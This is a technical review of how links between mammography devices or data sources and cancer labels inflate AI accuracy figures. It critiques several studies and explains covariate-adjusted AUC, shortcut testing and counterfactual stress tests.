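Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues list NLBSD as the only dataset from a screening programme, which overstates the shortage. BreastScreen Victoria, a screening programme, supplied half of the RSNA data. *ADMANI* (Frazer, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also lists "population screening" as a keyword for its Australian dataset, and *CSAW-CC (mammography)* is linked to a Swedish screening cohort. These last two datasets are harder to obtain, however, and developers use collections such as CMMD in large part because they are convenient.

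### The Newfoundland experiment

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues added cancers from two outside datasets, CMMD and CBIS-DDSM, to their Canadian screening data. They started from a network with Mammo-CLIP weights, learned in earlier training on mammograms, and kept those weights fixed. On top of it they trained a linear head, a final layer that computes a weighted sum of the network's outputs. They split the NLBSD patients into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

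They then retrained the head three times, once with added abnormal examinations from CMMD, once with some from CBIS-DDSM, and once with some from both. All the healthy examinations still came from NLBSD. Every image went through the same cropping and 0–1 scaling. The researchers tested each model on the same NLBSD images, using a threshold they had set on the original model. In a further test, they also added abnormal examinations from the outside datasets to the test set.

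| Training data | AUC on NLBSD (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC with outside positives in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLBSD only | 0.737 (0.686–0.785) | 0.66 | 0.66 | – |
| With CMMD | 0.644 (0.582–0.703) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.653 |
| With CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 (0.576–0.695) | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.651 |
| With both | 0.620 (0.550–0.684) | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.648 |

All three additions made the model worse at finding cancer in Newfoundland. The differences from the original model were statistically significant, but the test treated the four images of an examination as independent, and the researchers concede that this makes the p-values smaller than they should be. A fifth of 149 cancers is only about 30 women. With so few cancers, the gap between 0.640 and 0.620 is too small to support the researchers' claim that the loss grew as they added more sources.

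Scanned film differs from a digital image far more than digital images from two manufacturers differ from each other, so the CBIS-DDSM result is weak evidence about mammography machines in current use. The CMMD result is harder to dismiss because its images are digital and come from a GE machine, like those from Newfoundland, yet the AUC fell by almost the same amount. But CMMD also differs in its patients, who are Chinese women with biopsied lesions, so the effect of the machine cannot be separated from the effect of the patient population.

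To find the cause, the researchers trained a new head on the same frozen network to identify which dataset each examination came from. It correctly classified between 98.8% and 100% of the examinations from each dataset, with an average AUC of 0.9998. It could tell NLBSD and CMMD apart even though they share a manufacturer. The researchers conclude that the added positives pushed the cancer model towards detecting the source of an image instead of disease.

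Their own further test counts against that explanation. An AUC is an average over the positives, so if the healthy examinations stay the same, then

mixed AUC = *w* × *A*(outside) + (1 − *w*) × *A*(NLBSD),

where *w* is the share of the positives that come from outside and each *A* is the AUC for positives from one source against the healthy NLBSD examinations. CMMD has 3,712 images and NLBSD only 337 positive ones, so *w* was probably about 0.9. With a mixed AUC of 0.653 and an *A*(NLBSD) of 0.644, *A*(outside) comes to about 0.65. Even if *w* were only 0.5, it would be 0.66. A model that gave high scores to anything from CMMD would have an *A*(outside) near 1 and a mixed AUC of about 0.96.

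This is puzzling, because a linear head could separate the sources, and doing so would have helped it fit the training data. The choice of final model may have contributed, since the researchers kept the version with the best AUC on the validation images, which need not be the one that had learned most about the sources. The meaning of the label may also have changed. The paper calls the additions "cancer cases" in one place and "biopsy-confirmed abnormal cases" in another, and both outside collections include benign lesions. If the researchers labeled those lesions as positive, the head was learning to find biopsied lesions in general, not just cancer.

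The frozen network also limits how far the result applies, because training the whole network might have helped it ignore differences between the sources or exploit them. The experiment is fairly good evidence that adding positives from elsewhere can make a screening model less accurate, but weak evidence that a shortcut was the cause. A clearer test would be to add healthy examinations from the same outside machines, so that the source no longer predicted the label, and check whether accuracy recovered.

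### Cancer rates by machine in the RSNA data

The organisers of the RSNA competition balanced the sites more carefully. Trivedi and colleagues report selecting about 10,000 women from each site, including 400 with cancer. After exclusions, 4.1% of the Atlanta examinations and 4.0% of the Victoria ones showed cancer, so knowing the site barely helped to predict the label. But this did not balance the machines within each site.

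Kundu and colleagues counted the training images from each machine. The final row below is their total for Atlanta minus the counts for the machines they list. The shares of positive images are lower than 4% because only images of the affected breast count as positive.

| Machine | Images | With cancer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 1 | 8,221 | 154 | 1.87% |
| Victoria, 2 | 8,267 | 161 | 1.95% |
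| Victoria, 3 | 8,699 | 179 | 2.06% |
| Atlanta, 1 | 23,529 | 614 | 2.61% |
| Atlanta, 2 | 1,915 | 14 | 0.73% |
| Atlanta, 3 | 923 | 23 | 2.49% |
| Atlanta, 4 | 145 | 5 | 3.45% |
| Atlanta, unlisted | 3,007 | 8 | 0.27% |

Prevalence therefore differs by machine in this dataset, but almost entirely in Atlanta. The 3.45% figure is based on five cancer images, perhaps from two or three women, and means very little. The low figures are more reliable. The second Atlanta machine and the unlisted ones together have 22 cancer images out of 4,922, compared with about 111 expected at Atlanta's average rate.

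Kundu and colleagues measured the association between machine and cancer with Cramér's V, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. For a label with two values,

*V*² = Σ *w*ₘ(*p*ₘ − *p*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)],

where *w*ₘ is the share of images from machine *m*, *p*ₘ is the prevalence on that machine and *p* is the prevalence overall. They report a *V* of 0.043, and the counts in the table give the same value. Nearly half of *V*² comes from the unlisted machines, which supply only 5% of the images.

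*V* is small whenever a disease is rare, so a value of 0.043 does not mean the link is negligible. If half the images came from a machine with 1% prevalence and half from one with 3%, *V* would still be only 0.07. The device-only AUC is easier to interpret. For the RSNA training data it is about 0.57, compared with 0.65 for manufacturer alone in the Galician collection and about 0.95 for source alone in the mixture of NLBSD and CMMD. A network trained on the RSNA data could therefore gain a little from recognising the machine, while one trained on the mixture could get close to a perfect training score without using any information about the breast.

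EMBED has a similar but weaker pattern (*V* = 0.026). The share of positive images ranged from 2.31% on the GE Senographe Essential to 4.76% on the GE Pristina, which had only 19 positives.

### Checking a dataset before training

As a basic check before training, developers can tabulate cancers and healthy examinations by device and look for empty or nearly empty cells, such as the missing Philips positives in Galicia. Tsue and colleagues did this for scanner model, data source, examination type and the presence of view markers. Zufiria and colleagues compared header entries, including machine, hospital, age and display settings, between positives and negatives. They then compared the distribution of pixel values in the two groups, which can expose a difference that the headers do not record.

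Counting examinations by manufacturer alone is not enough. In the Galician data, excluding the Philips examinations lowers the manufacturer-only AUC from 0.65 to 0.54, which is close to chance, but the positives and negatives would still come from different machines in different hospitals. Examinations therefore have to be counted by individual device, and ideally by software version, with separate tables for year, site and type of examination.

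Published datasets often lack the information needed to audit the link between device and diagnosis. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* gives the share of images from each of four scanner types in a large New York dataset, from 12.65% for the Siemens Mammomat Novation DR to 40.92% for the Lorad Selenia. An audit also needs the number of cancers on each type. The RSNA files identify the machine used for every image, but the organisers removed the dates to protect privacy. Users therefore cannot check whether the cancers and the healthy examinations come from the same years, or whether a hospital changed its equipment in between.

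## How a link between device and diagnosis inflates accuracy, and how to test for it

The device-only AUC gives the accuracy of a model that scores images only by the device that took them. A real model's scores depend on both the device and the breast. Its pooled AUC depends partly on how well it separates cancers from non-cancers on the same device, and partly on how its scores differ between devices.

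### The pooled AUC as a sum over pairs of devices

Each comparison behind the AUC pairs a randomly chosen cancer with a randomly chosen non-cancer. In a test set with several devices, let *p*(a) be the share of the cancers that come from device a, and *q*(b) the share of the non-cancers that come from device b. The two choices are independent, so the cancer comes from a and the non-cancer from b with probability *p*(a) × *q*(b). Write AUC(a, b) for the chance that a cancer on a outscores a non-cancer on b. Adding up every combination of devices gives

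pooled AUC = Σ *p*(a) × *q*(b) × AUC(a, b).

When a and b are the same device, AUC(a, b) is the within-device AUC. The other terms compare women imaged on different devices, and a link between device and diagnosis distorts the total by changing their weight. The formula is exact for any distribution of scores.

Suppose that on each of two devices, A and B, the scores of cancers and of non-cancers follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the within-device AUC is 0.80. For such curves, AUC = Φ(gap / √2), where the gap is the difference between the two averages and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.80 therefore corresponds to a gap of 1.19. Now suppose device B adds 1 to every score. Cancers on B then score 2.19 higher on average than non-cancers on A, and outscore them 94% of the time. Cancers on A score only 0.19 higher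 on average than non-cancers on B, and outscore them 55% of the time.

| Cancer on | Non-cancer on | AUC for the pair | Weight if B has 80% of cancers, 20% of non-cancers | Weight if B has half of each | Weight if B has 20% of cancers, 80% of non-cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B | B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| B | A | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| A | B | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
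| **Pooled AUC** | | | **0.88** | **0.77** | **0.65** |

The three cases differ only in the make-up of the test set. The model is the same, and it separates the women equally well on either device.

In the middle case, the pooled AUC is too low even though device and diagnosis are unrelated. The extra point raises the AUC by 0.14 for pairs with the cancer on B and the non-cancer on A, but lowers it by 0.25 for the reverse pairs. The drop is larger because cancers already score higher in most pairs, which leaves the AUC less room to rise than to fall. The pooled AUC exceeds 0.80 only if the odds of cancer are more than about 1.8 times as high on B as on A. In the first case they are 16 times as high. At a ratio of about 1.8 the errors cancel, and the pooled AUC is 0.80 even though device B shifts all its scores by a full standard deviation.

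A larger shift has a limited effect because it cannot change comparisons within a device. If B added a million points, the pooled AUC would be 0.90 in the first case and 0.30, well below chance, in the last.

Tsue and colleagues derive the same sum for two datasets and explore it by simulation. One simulated dataset always had 20% cancers and no shift. They varied the cancer rate of the other from 10% to 99% and its shift from 0 to 4 standard deviations, averaging 100 runs for each combination. In one example, two datasets each with an AUC of 0.70 had a combined AUC of 0.85. They call it an "AUC paradox" when the combined AUC is higher than the AUC of each dataset. When the cancer rates were equal, the combined AUC stayed close to the true value for shifts below about 0.4 but was too low for larger shifts. In the example above, a shift of 0.4 with equal shares lowers the combined AUC by less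 than 0.005. The simulation assumed normally distributed scores, which real models may not produce, so 0.4 is only a rough guide.

Tsue and colleagues suggest that organisers of trials for regulatory approval should consider equalising cancer rates across sites. That would guard against inflated accuracy, which is probably the worse error for a regulator. It does not help when the cancers come from one manufacturer's machines and the healthy examinations from another's, as in some evaluations of commercial systems, because every comparison between a cancer and a healthy examination is then also a comparison between devices.

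### Comparing each woman with others on the same device

The simplest remedy is to report the AUC for each device separately. But when there are many devices, some will have too few cancers for a useful estimate, and people comparing two AIs usually want a single number. *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve* (Janes and Pepe, 2006) proposes one. The AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and a covariate here is any recorded factor that may affect the scores. One of the paper's examples is a study at several centres where differences in equipment shift the scores of patients with and without the disease equally.

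To adjust for device, an evaluator replaces each woman's score with its percentile among the non-cancers from the same device. A score of 40 becomes 95 if 95% of the healthy women on that device scored lower. The ordinary AUC of these percentiles is the covariate-adjusted AUC. It equals

adjusted AUC = Σ *p*(d) × AUC(d, d),

which is the average of the within-device AUCs, weighted by the share of cancers from each device. In the example with devices A and B it is 0.80 for all three test sets.

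Janes and Pepe illustrate the problem with prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood test for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older, and older men tend to have higher PSA levels anyway, so some of the test's accuracy in the pooled ROC curve is really due to age. Janes and Pepe also warn that choosing healthy controls to match the patients, for instance in age, does not solve the problem unless the analysis also adjusts for the matched factor. Without this adjustment, the ROC curve is too low, as it is above when half of each group is on device B.

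The adjusted AUC measures performance as if each device had its own threshold, but many clinics would use one threshold for all devices. In the example, a threshold that flags 10% of healthy women on device A flags 39% on device B. The adjusted AUC of 0.80 does not reflect this difference, so evaluators also need to report the recall rate on each device.

An average can also hide a device on which the AI works badly. If 90% of cancers come from a device with an AUC of 0.90 and 10% from one with an AUC of 0.60, the adjusted AUC is 0.87. *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) recommends a separate ROC curve for each group when accuracy differs between groups, and the adjusted curve when only the scores differ.

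*ROCnReg* (2020) and *Accommodating covariates in ROC analysis* (2009) describe software for the calculation in the statistics programs R and Stata, respectively. *A new test for assessing the covariate effect in ROC curves* (2024) adds a formal test of whether the adjusted and pooled curves differ. Finding no difference would not rule out an effect of the device, since opposite errors can cancel and make the two curves agree.

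None of these methods works for a device that supplied only cancers, because there are no non-cancers to compare them with. The Chinese dataset CMMD has benign lesions but no healthy women, so a within-device AUC would measure only how well an AI separates cancers from benign lesions. Adjusting for device also doesn't account for other differences between women examined on the same device. If a clinic used one machine for both screening and diagnosing lumps, the type of examination could still inflate the within-device AUC.

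### A model that looked better on two datasets than on either

The 2023 study by Tsue and colleagues still seems to be the most direct test of these problems in mammography, because the researchers looked for the shortcuts, tried to remove them and then measured what was left. The study is somewhat dated because it used a small network, EfficientNet-B0, and images from 2008 to 2017.

The training set had 120,112 examinations from Washington University in St. Louis, 3,467 of which showed cancer, and 16,693 from the UK's OPTIMAM database, 5,655 of which showed cancer. The test set had 11,593 US screening examinations with 102 cancers and 1,880 UK examinations with 590 cancers. The US cancer rate in the test set was 0.9%, which is typical of screening, while the UK rate was 31.4% because that collection was deliberately rich in cancers.

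The original model had an AUC of 0.838 on the US examinations and 0.892 on the UK ones, but 0.945 on both together. This is possible because most of the cancers in the test set were from the UK and most of the non-cancers were from the US. For a randomly chosen pair of one cancer and one non-cancer, there was a 77% chance that the cancer was from the UK and the non-cancer from the US, and a 1.5% chance of the reverse. Predicting cancer from the country alone would therefore give an AUC of 0.88.

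Tsue and colleagues also varied the mix of US and UK examinations in the test set. Adding even a few UK examinations raised the original model's AUC sharply. The AUC kept rising until the UK share reached 30%, then fell as more of the non-cancers also came from the UK. An evaluator could therefore get a range of results from the same model by changing the mix.

### Four checks for a shortcut

Tsue and colleagues used four checks on each suspected shortcut, and each has its own blind spot.

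**Cancer rates.** The first test compared cancer rates between the countries, between screening and diagnostic examinations, and between scanner models. This shows whether the data contained a shortcut, but not whether the AI model used it. It also misses any cue that nobody recorded.

**Score distributions.** Next they compared the model's scores for US and UK examinations, separating cancers from non-cancers because the higher UK cancer rate would otherwise raise the UK average. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap, and shifting a normal curve by one standard deviation gives 0.38. The original model gave UK examinations higher scores on average for both cancers and non-cancers.

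Higher scores for healthy women suggest but do not prove that the image source is responsible. The UK women in the test set were older, averaging 63.3 years against 57.1, and a model may reasonably score older women's breasts differently. Matching on age would rule out that explanation, but others could remain.

The researchers then built two test sets. The bias-aligned set had only UK cancers and US non-cancers, and the bias-conflicting set had only US cancers and UK non-cancers. A model that tended to score UK images higher would therefore have a higher AUC on the aligned set. The difference was 0.367. Together with the published AUCs and counts, this implies AUCs of about 0.98 on the aligned set and 0.61 on the conflicting set. A shift of roughly 1.2 standard deviations in the model's scores between the countries would produce both values.

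The gap is striking, but it could reflect the difficulty of the cases as well as their source. If the UK cancers were larger and easier to see, the model would score them above US non-cancers more often even without a shortcut. The higher scores for healthy UK women make this unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could still explain part of it.

**Predicting the source.** Finally, the researchers trained a new network to tell US images from UK ones, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. They also trained a simple statistical model to predict the country from the 1,280 numbers (features) that the cancer model computes just before its final score. This simple model reached an AUC of 0.872.

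The new network shows only that the images differ in recognisable ways. The result from the features is more relevant, because the cancer score is computed from those same features. But the final step may give little or no weight to the features that reveal the source. A feature may also reveal the source as a by-product of measuring something useful, such as breast density.

In the experiment with view markers alone, the network reached a US AUC of 0.691. The higher cancer rate in images without markers probably doesn't fully explain this result, because the image counts imply that the presence or absence of a marker would give an AUC of only about 0.59. The difference may arise because the counts and the AUC cover different examinations, or because the network also used the type or number of views.

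The marker experiment shows that the cue was good enough to beat chance, but not how much a model would rely on it when the images also include the breast. The researchers removed all markings outside the breast before training their other models and did not report a comparison with a model trained on images that kept them.

### What the repairs achieved

To break the link between country and cancer, the researchers drew cancers and non-cancers equally from both datasets during training. They kept this sampling for the next model and also removed all diagnostic examinations from its training data. The last column below is the covariate-adjusted AUC, calculated here from the published figures with country as the covariate.

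| Model | US AUC | UK AUC | Pooled AUC | Adjusted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.838 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.884 |
| Balanced by dataset | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.920 | 0.910 |
| Balanced, screening only | 0.882 | 0.919 | 0.905 | 0.914 |

Pooled AUC ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order, so a developer who used it to choose between them would have picked the one that did worst in both countries. Tsue and colleagues avoided a similar mistake during training by choosing the final version of each model based on the average of its AUCs in the two countries.

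Balanced sampling cut the gap between aligned and conflicting cases from 0.367 to 0.092, and the AUC for predicting the country from the features fell from 0.872 to 0.692. Both changes are consistent with the model relying less on the source of the image. The gain in the US AUC is less certain, because with 102 cancers the confidence intervals overlap widely (0.792–0.878 before and 0.818–0.898 after).

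Diagnostic examinations caused a similar problem within the US data. The balanced model had an AUC of 0.861 on screening examinations and 0.862 on diagnostic ones, but 0.903 on both together. Removing diagnostic examinations from training discarded 2,617 of the 3,467 US training cancers, yet the screening AUC did not fall in either country. The US AUC on diagnostic examinations did fall, from 0.862 to 0.809. That trade-off is acceptable for a screening product but poor for a hospital that wants to use the same model in its assessment clinic.

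The main reason to remove a shortcut is to make a model work better at new hospitals. The study cannot show that the repairs did this, because all the test examinations came from the same two sources as the training data. The company Whiterabbit AI funded the work. This is perhaps more of a concern for the claims about the repairs than for those about the faults, since most of the findings are unflattering to models of this kind.

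### The two Hologic scanners

The country results involve much more than the mammography machine. The same study also made a narrower comparison between two models from one manufacturer, the Hologic Selenia and the newer Selenia Dimensions. A network trained to distinguish their images had an AUC of 0.978, higher than the AUC for distinguishing the two countries. Cancer was more common on the newer scanner in both countries, so a model could have used the scanner as a shortcut for predicting cancer.

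For the model trained on balanced, screening-only data, the AUCs were as follows.

| | Older scanner | Newer scanner | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.925 | 0.860 | 0.882 |
| UK | 0.919 | 0.882 | 0.919 |

There was no AUC paradox, as neither pooled AUC was higher than both of its subgroup AUCs. But the model generally gave higher scores to images from the newer scanner. The AUC was higher on aligned cases (cancers on the newer scanner, non-cancers on the older) than on conflicting cases, by 0.083 in the US and 0.102 in the UK.

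A pooled AUC can be inflated even if it is no higher than one of the two within-scanner AUCs. Weighted by cancers, the within-scanner AUCs average 0.869 in the US and 0.915 in the UK, so the pooled AUCs are higher by 0.013 and 0.004. These differences may be due to chance. The scanner could not have inflated the pooled AUCs much in any case, because predicting cancer from the scanner alone would give an AUC of 0.61 on the US test set and 0.54 on the UK one.

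The main weakness is the small number of cases. Only 14 US cancers in the test set came from the older scanner, and the interval for that scanner's AUC runs from 0.867 to 0.978. The researchers could not clearly tell whether US cancers scored higher on the newer scanner. The UK test set had 534 cancers on the older scanner but only 31 non-cancers on the newer one, so its conflicting comparison depends heavily on those 31 women.

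Balanced sampling also made the scanner easier to predict from the cancer model's features. The AUC for this prediction rose from 0.669 to 0.723, then fell back to 0.680 when the researchers removed diagnostic examinations. They had balanced the data by country, not by scanner, and the training counts for screening examinations may explain the rise.

| Training data | Cancer rate, older scanner | Cancer rate, newer scanner |
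|---|---|---|
| US | 0.5% (143 cancers) | 1.1% (707 cancers) |
| UK | 28.0% (3,937 cancers) | 57.4% (487 cancers) |
| US and UK together | 8.9% | 1.9% |

The newer scanner had the higher cancer rate within each country but the lower rate in the combined data, because most of the cancers came from the UK, where nearly all the examinations used the older scanner. When the two countries are sampled equally, the newer scanner accounts for about 47% of the cancers and 35% of the non-cancers, so it becomes associated with cancer rather than with its absence, at least in the screening examinations.

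This would explain why the model later scored the newer scanner's images higher, and it could explain the rise in scanner information. Alternatively, the features may simply have differed from one training run to the next. The study's confidence intervals cover chance variation in the test images, but not variation between runs.

Balancing country and scanner together would avoid the reversal, but the researchers had too few examinations from the older US scanner to try it. That group included 143 cancers, so a developer would have to train repeatedly on the same few images or discard most of the cancers from the other groups.

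### Comparing performance between machines

More recently, Kundu and colleagues compared a cancer model's accuracy across a larger number of machines, using the US collection EMBED and the RSNA competition data. They found few significant differences. The only one in the RSNA data was that one machine had a lower positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are cancer.

Positive predictive value is a poor way to detect a fault in the model because it depends on prevalence. An AI with 75% sensitivity and 94.6% specificity has a positive predictive value of 10% if 0.8% of women have cancer, and 22% if 2% do. Cancer rates differed several-fold between some of the RSNA machines, so the AI could have a low positive predictive value on one of them even if it treated all machines alike.

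The lack of other differences is only mildly reassuring, because most EMBED images came from one machine model, the Selenia Dimensions, so few cancers were imaged on the others. An AI model can also have the same AUC on every machine and still give images from one of them higher scores for no medical reason, because adding a constant to all of a device's scores doesn't change the AUC within that device.

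### Why recognising the device is not enough

A network that can recognise a device or dataset does not necessarily use this information to detect disease, though researchers often treat the ability as evidence that it does. In the Newfoundland experiment, the network's features revealed the source almost perfectly, but the cancer model seems to have made little use of it. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues had frozen the network, so its features already contained information about the source before it was used to find cancer in these datasets, and the shortcut cannot have put it there.

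*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes a direct test of whether a model uses an attribute to make its predictions. The test varies how much information about the attribute the model encodes and checks whether the model's errors change as a result. The paper applies it to age in chest X-rays, using a model that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

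The researchers gave the network a second output that predicted age. Strengthening the training signal from this output made the network's features hold more information about age, and reversing it removed some. They trained five models at each of 25 settings of this signal, 125 in total. For each model, they measured how well its features predicted age and how much its rates of true and false positives varied with the patient's age. If models with more information about age also have more uneven error rates, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

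To check the method, they made one training set in which patients with effusion were about 11 years older than the rest and another in which the ages roughly matched. The rank correlation between age information and unevenness was 0.67 in the first and not significant in the second. In the original data, where the age gap was about three years, it was 0.22.

The most useful comparison is between models whose features contained similar amounts of information about age, predicting it with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Among these, models trained on the matched data had error rates that varied by about 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on the skewed data.

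Brown and colleagues also found a case where the usual warning signs were misleading. A skin model's features held a lot of information about age, acne patients in its training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model missed acne more often in older people. But changing the amount of age information in the features had no significant effect on this gap, which may have had another cause, such as acne looking different in older patients.

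For mammography, a developer could replace age with the device and compare sensitivity and false positives between devices. The test would need far more cancers than Tsue and colleagues had. With 14 cancers on a scanner, one extra miss lowers sensitivity by 7 percentage points, which could easily hide the pattern. Brown and colleagues caution that the method also needs models that vary widely in how strongly they encode the attribute, and that it detects a shortcut but does not measure the size of its effect. Because the method requires retraining the model, a hospital cannot use it on a commercial product.

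*ShortKit-ML*, a software toolkit, combines several ways of looking for shortcuts in a network's features. Using several checks is sensible because they fail for different reasons. But if they all depend on what the features contain, their agreement does not show that the cancer score would change if the device did.

### Changing the device in the image

A more direct approach is to alter the image to look as if it came from another device and see whether the model's output changes. The main advantage is that this can reveal a shortcut even when no unbiased test set exists, as *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) points out. The paper's example is the angle of a chest X-ray, which can become linked to effusion in the training data.

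Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tried this on mammograms from EMBED in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained an image generator on mammograms from several scanners, each labelled with its scanner type. The generator reduces an image to numbers meant to describe everything except the scanner, then rebuilds the image from those numbers and a different scanner label. The result should show the same breast as another scanner would have captured it.

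The researchers trained nine models, three for each of three network designs, to estimate breast density in four categories. All the training images came from the Selenia Dimensions. They then altered Selenia Dimensions test images to resemble images from three other scanners, and compared the resulting change in AUC with the change on real images from those scanners. The real and altered images had the same mix of density categories, so a difference in that mix could not explain the result.

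The altered images predicted the direction of the change in 96% of the 27 comparisons, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.69. Common stress tests, which add blur or change brightness, contrast or sharpness, suggested that the models would lose very little accuracy, but the losses on real images from the other scanners were substantial.

The size of the change was harder to predict. The figures below are average errors in the predicted change in AUC, so lower is better.

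| Scanner | Altered to resemble the scanner | Best of the common stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| Senograph 2000D | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Lorad Selenia | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Clearview CSm | 0.003 | 0.013 |

The generator was clearly better for one scanner, about the same for another and slightly worse for the Lorad Selenia. It underestimated the loss most on the Senograph 2000D. The 27 comparisons share scanners, test images and network designs, so they are weaker evidence than 27 independent experiments.

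This is promising for predicting how a model will perform on a different scanner, but it does not yet test whether a model uses a shortcut to detect cancer. To test that, a researcher could take mammograms of healthy women from a device whose patients have a low cancer rate, alter them to resemble images from a device whose patients have a high rate, and see whether the cancer scores rise. Unlike shortcut testing, this would work on a commercial product if the product accepted altered images.

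The answer would be reliable only if the generator changed nothing but the device's effect on the image. Stammel and colleagues assume that scanner type affects the image and has no causal link to the other attributes in their model. If one scanner mostly served women with denser breasts, the generator might learn to add density along with the scanner's contrast, and a rise in the cancer score would be partly legitimate. The generator might also smooth away specks of calcium or the fine spikes at the edge of a tumour. Losing these details may hardly matter for estimating density, but it could hide a cancer.

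## Research models tested on a manufacturer they were not trained on

Altering an image to imitate another device gives only an estimate of how well a model will perform on that device. Researchers who train their own model can measure this directly by leaving one manufacturer's images out of the training data and testing the model on them. Few such experiments exist for mammography, and the most carefully controlled one is about breast density, not cancer.

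### Breast density on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines

Hickman and colleagues used mammograms of 10,156 women aged 47 to 73 from the UK's OPTIMAM database. All were screened between 2012 and 2015, and none had cancer. Volpara, a commercial program, estimated how much of each breast's volume was dense tissue. The researchers labelled a woman "dense" if the figure was above 9.37%, a cut-off meant to pick out the top quarter. The networks had to reproduce that label from the processed images.

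One network trained on Hologic images, one on GE images and one on an even mix of Hologic, GE and Siemens images. Each training set contained 2,169 women, so the mixed set had only 723 per manufacturer. The test sets contained 540 women each for Hologic and GE, 395 for Siemens and 552 for an even mix, and no woman appeared in more than one set.

| Training images | AUC on Hologic | AUC on GE | AUC on Siemens |
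|---|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| GE | 0.63–0.68 | 0.97 | 0.63–0.68 |
| Mixed | Similar to the Hologic model | Between the other two models | Highest of the three |

The Hologic model was almost perfect on Hologic images and little better than chance on GE images. It did much better on Siemens images, but its AUC was still 0.90 rather than the 0.98 it reached on Hologic images, so it put about 10 in 100 pairs of women in the wrong order instead of 2. Hickman and colleagues write in their summary that algorithms "cannot transfer their knowledge to a mammogram from an unseen manufacturer", which is too strong given the AUC of 0.90 on Siemens images.

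The mixed model did best on the mixed test set and on Siemens images. On GE images it was significantly worse than the GE model, perhaps because its training data included only a third as many women imaged on GE machines. Its training data also included only a third as many women imaged on Hologic machines as the Hologic model's, yet it matched that model on Hologic images, possibly because it was also trained on Siemens images, which seem to resemble Hologic ones. But the mixed model's results on Hologic and GE images were more uncertain than any others, so the match is only approximate.

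Hickman and colleagues also estimated the probability that one model is better than another across all four test sets. It was 75% for the mixed model over the Hologic model, 96% for the mixed model over the GE model and 75% for the Hologic model over the GE model. Each figure comes from only four comparisons, and the fourth test set is a blend of data from the same three manufacturers. The estimates also give each test set equal weight, which would not suit a clinic that owns only GE machines.

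### Could something other than the machines explain the result?

Women at different clinics differ, and so did the women in this study.

| | Hologic | GE | Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 59.7 | 59.4 | 62.0 |
| Average compressed breast thickness (mm) | 56.5 | 58.4 | 52.4 |
| Average density | 7.72% | 7.23% | 8.86% |
| Density at which the top quarter begins | 9.37% | 9.05% | 11.5% |

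The single cut-off of 9.37% therefore labelled as dense a quarter of the Hologic women, a slightly smaller share of the GE women, and probably about 35% of the Siemens women, judging by the Siemens quartiles. The share of dense women does not directly affect the AUC, but the number of women close to the cut-off does, because the two groups are hardest to tell apart there.

Differences between the women cannot explain the Hologic model's collapse on GE images. The women examined on GE and Hologic machines were similar in age and breast density, and the GE model reached 0.97 on the same GE test images, so those images contained the information needed for the task and the Hologic model failed to use it. The women examined on Siemens machines differed most from the Hologic group, yet the Hologic model transferred best to their images. If differences between the women were the main cause, the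 model should have done worse on Siemens images than on GE images.

The AUC of 0.90 on Siemens images is harder to interpret. There were too few Siemens examinations to train a Siemens-only model, so the highest attainable AUC is unknown. The mixed model did significantly better, so at least part of the loss was avoidable.

Using the same cut-off for every manufacturer also makes the label correlate with the manufacturer in the mixed data. If about 35% of women scanned on Siemens machines and 25% of the others are classed as having dense breasts, predicting the label from the manufacturer alone gives an AUC of about 0.56. A model trained on the mixed data could therefore gain slightly by recognising Siemens images, but not enough to explain its lead.

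The researchers trained five more Hologic models on separate groups of women, 13,554 in all, to check whether chance in training could explain the differences. Their AUCs on the Hologic test set ranged from 0.974 to 0.982, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so luck does not explain the high score on Hologic images. But the researchers did not test these five models on GE or Siemens images. Results there may vary far more, because nothing in the training controls how a network responds to images unlike any it has seen. The 0.56 and the 0.90 each come from a single trained model. Another model might score 0.65 on GE instead of 0.56, although a score near 0.97 seems very unlikely.

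The experiment also does not show whether the detector or the processing was responsible. Hickman's doctoral research also covers unprocessed images, according to his University of Surrey profile, *Alistair Hickman*. UKRI's funding record *Development and use of new and derived data* describes another doctoral project at Surrey that would alter one unprocessed image to imitate a different detector, dose or manufacturer's processing. Changing one of these at a time would separate their effects.

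Density is a property of the whole breast, and estimating it depends largely on the grey levels of fat and gland. Detecting a cancer may depend on a few specks or a distorted edge. A manufacturer's contrast curve could therefore harm density estimates more than cancer detection, while sharpening could harm cancer detection more, so the 0.56 isn't a reliable guide to how a cancer model would perform.

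### Finding masses on unfamiliar machines

An older experiment comes closer to cancer detection. Garrucho, Kushibar and colleagues (2022), in *Domain generalization in deep learning based mass detection in mammography*, trained eight networks to draw boxes around masses, which are lumps that may be benign or malignant. All 2,864 training images were OPTIMAM images from Hologic machines. They then tested the networks on Siemens, GE and Philips images from OPTIMAM and on two Portuguese collections, INbreast and BCDR, both from Siemens machines.

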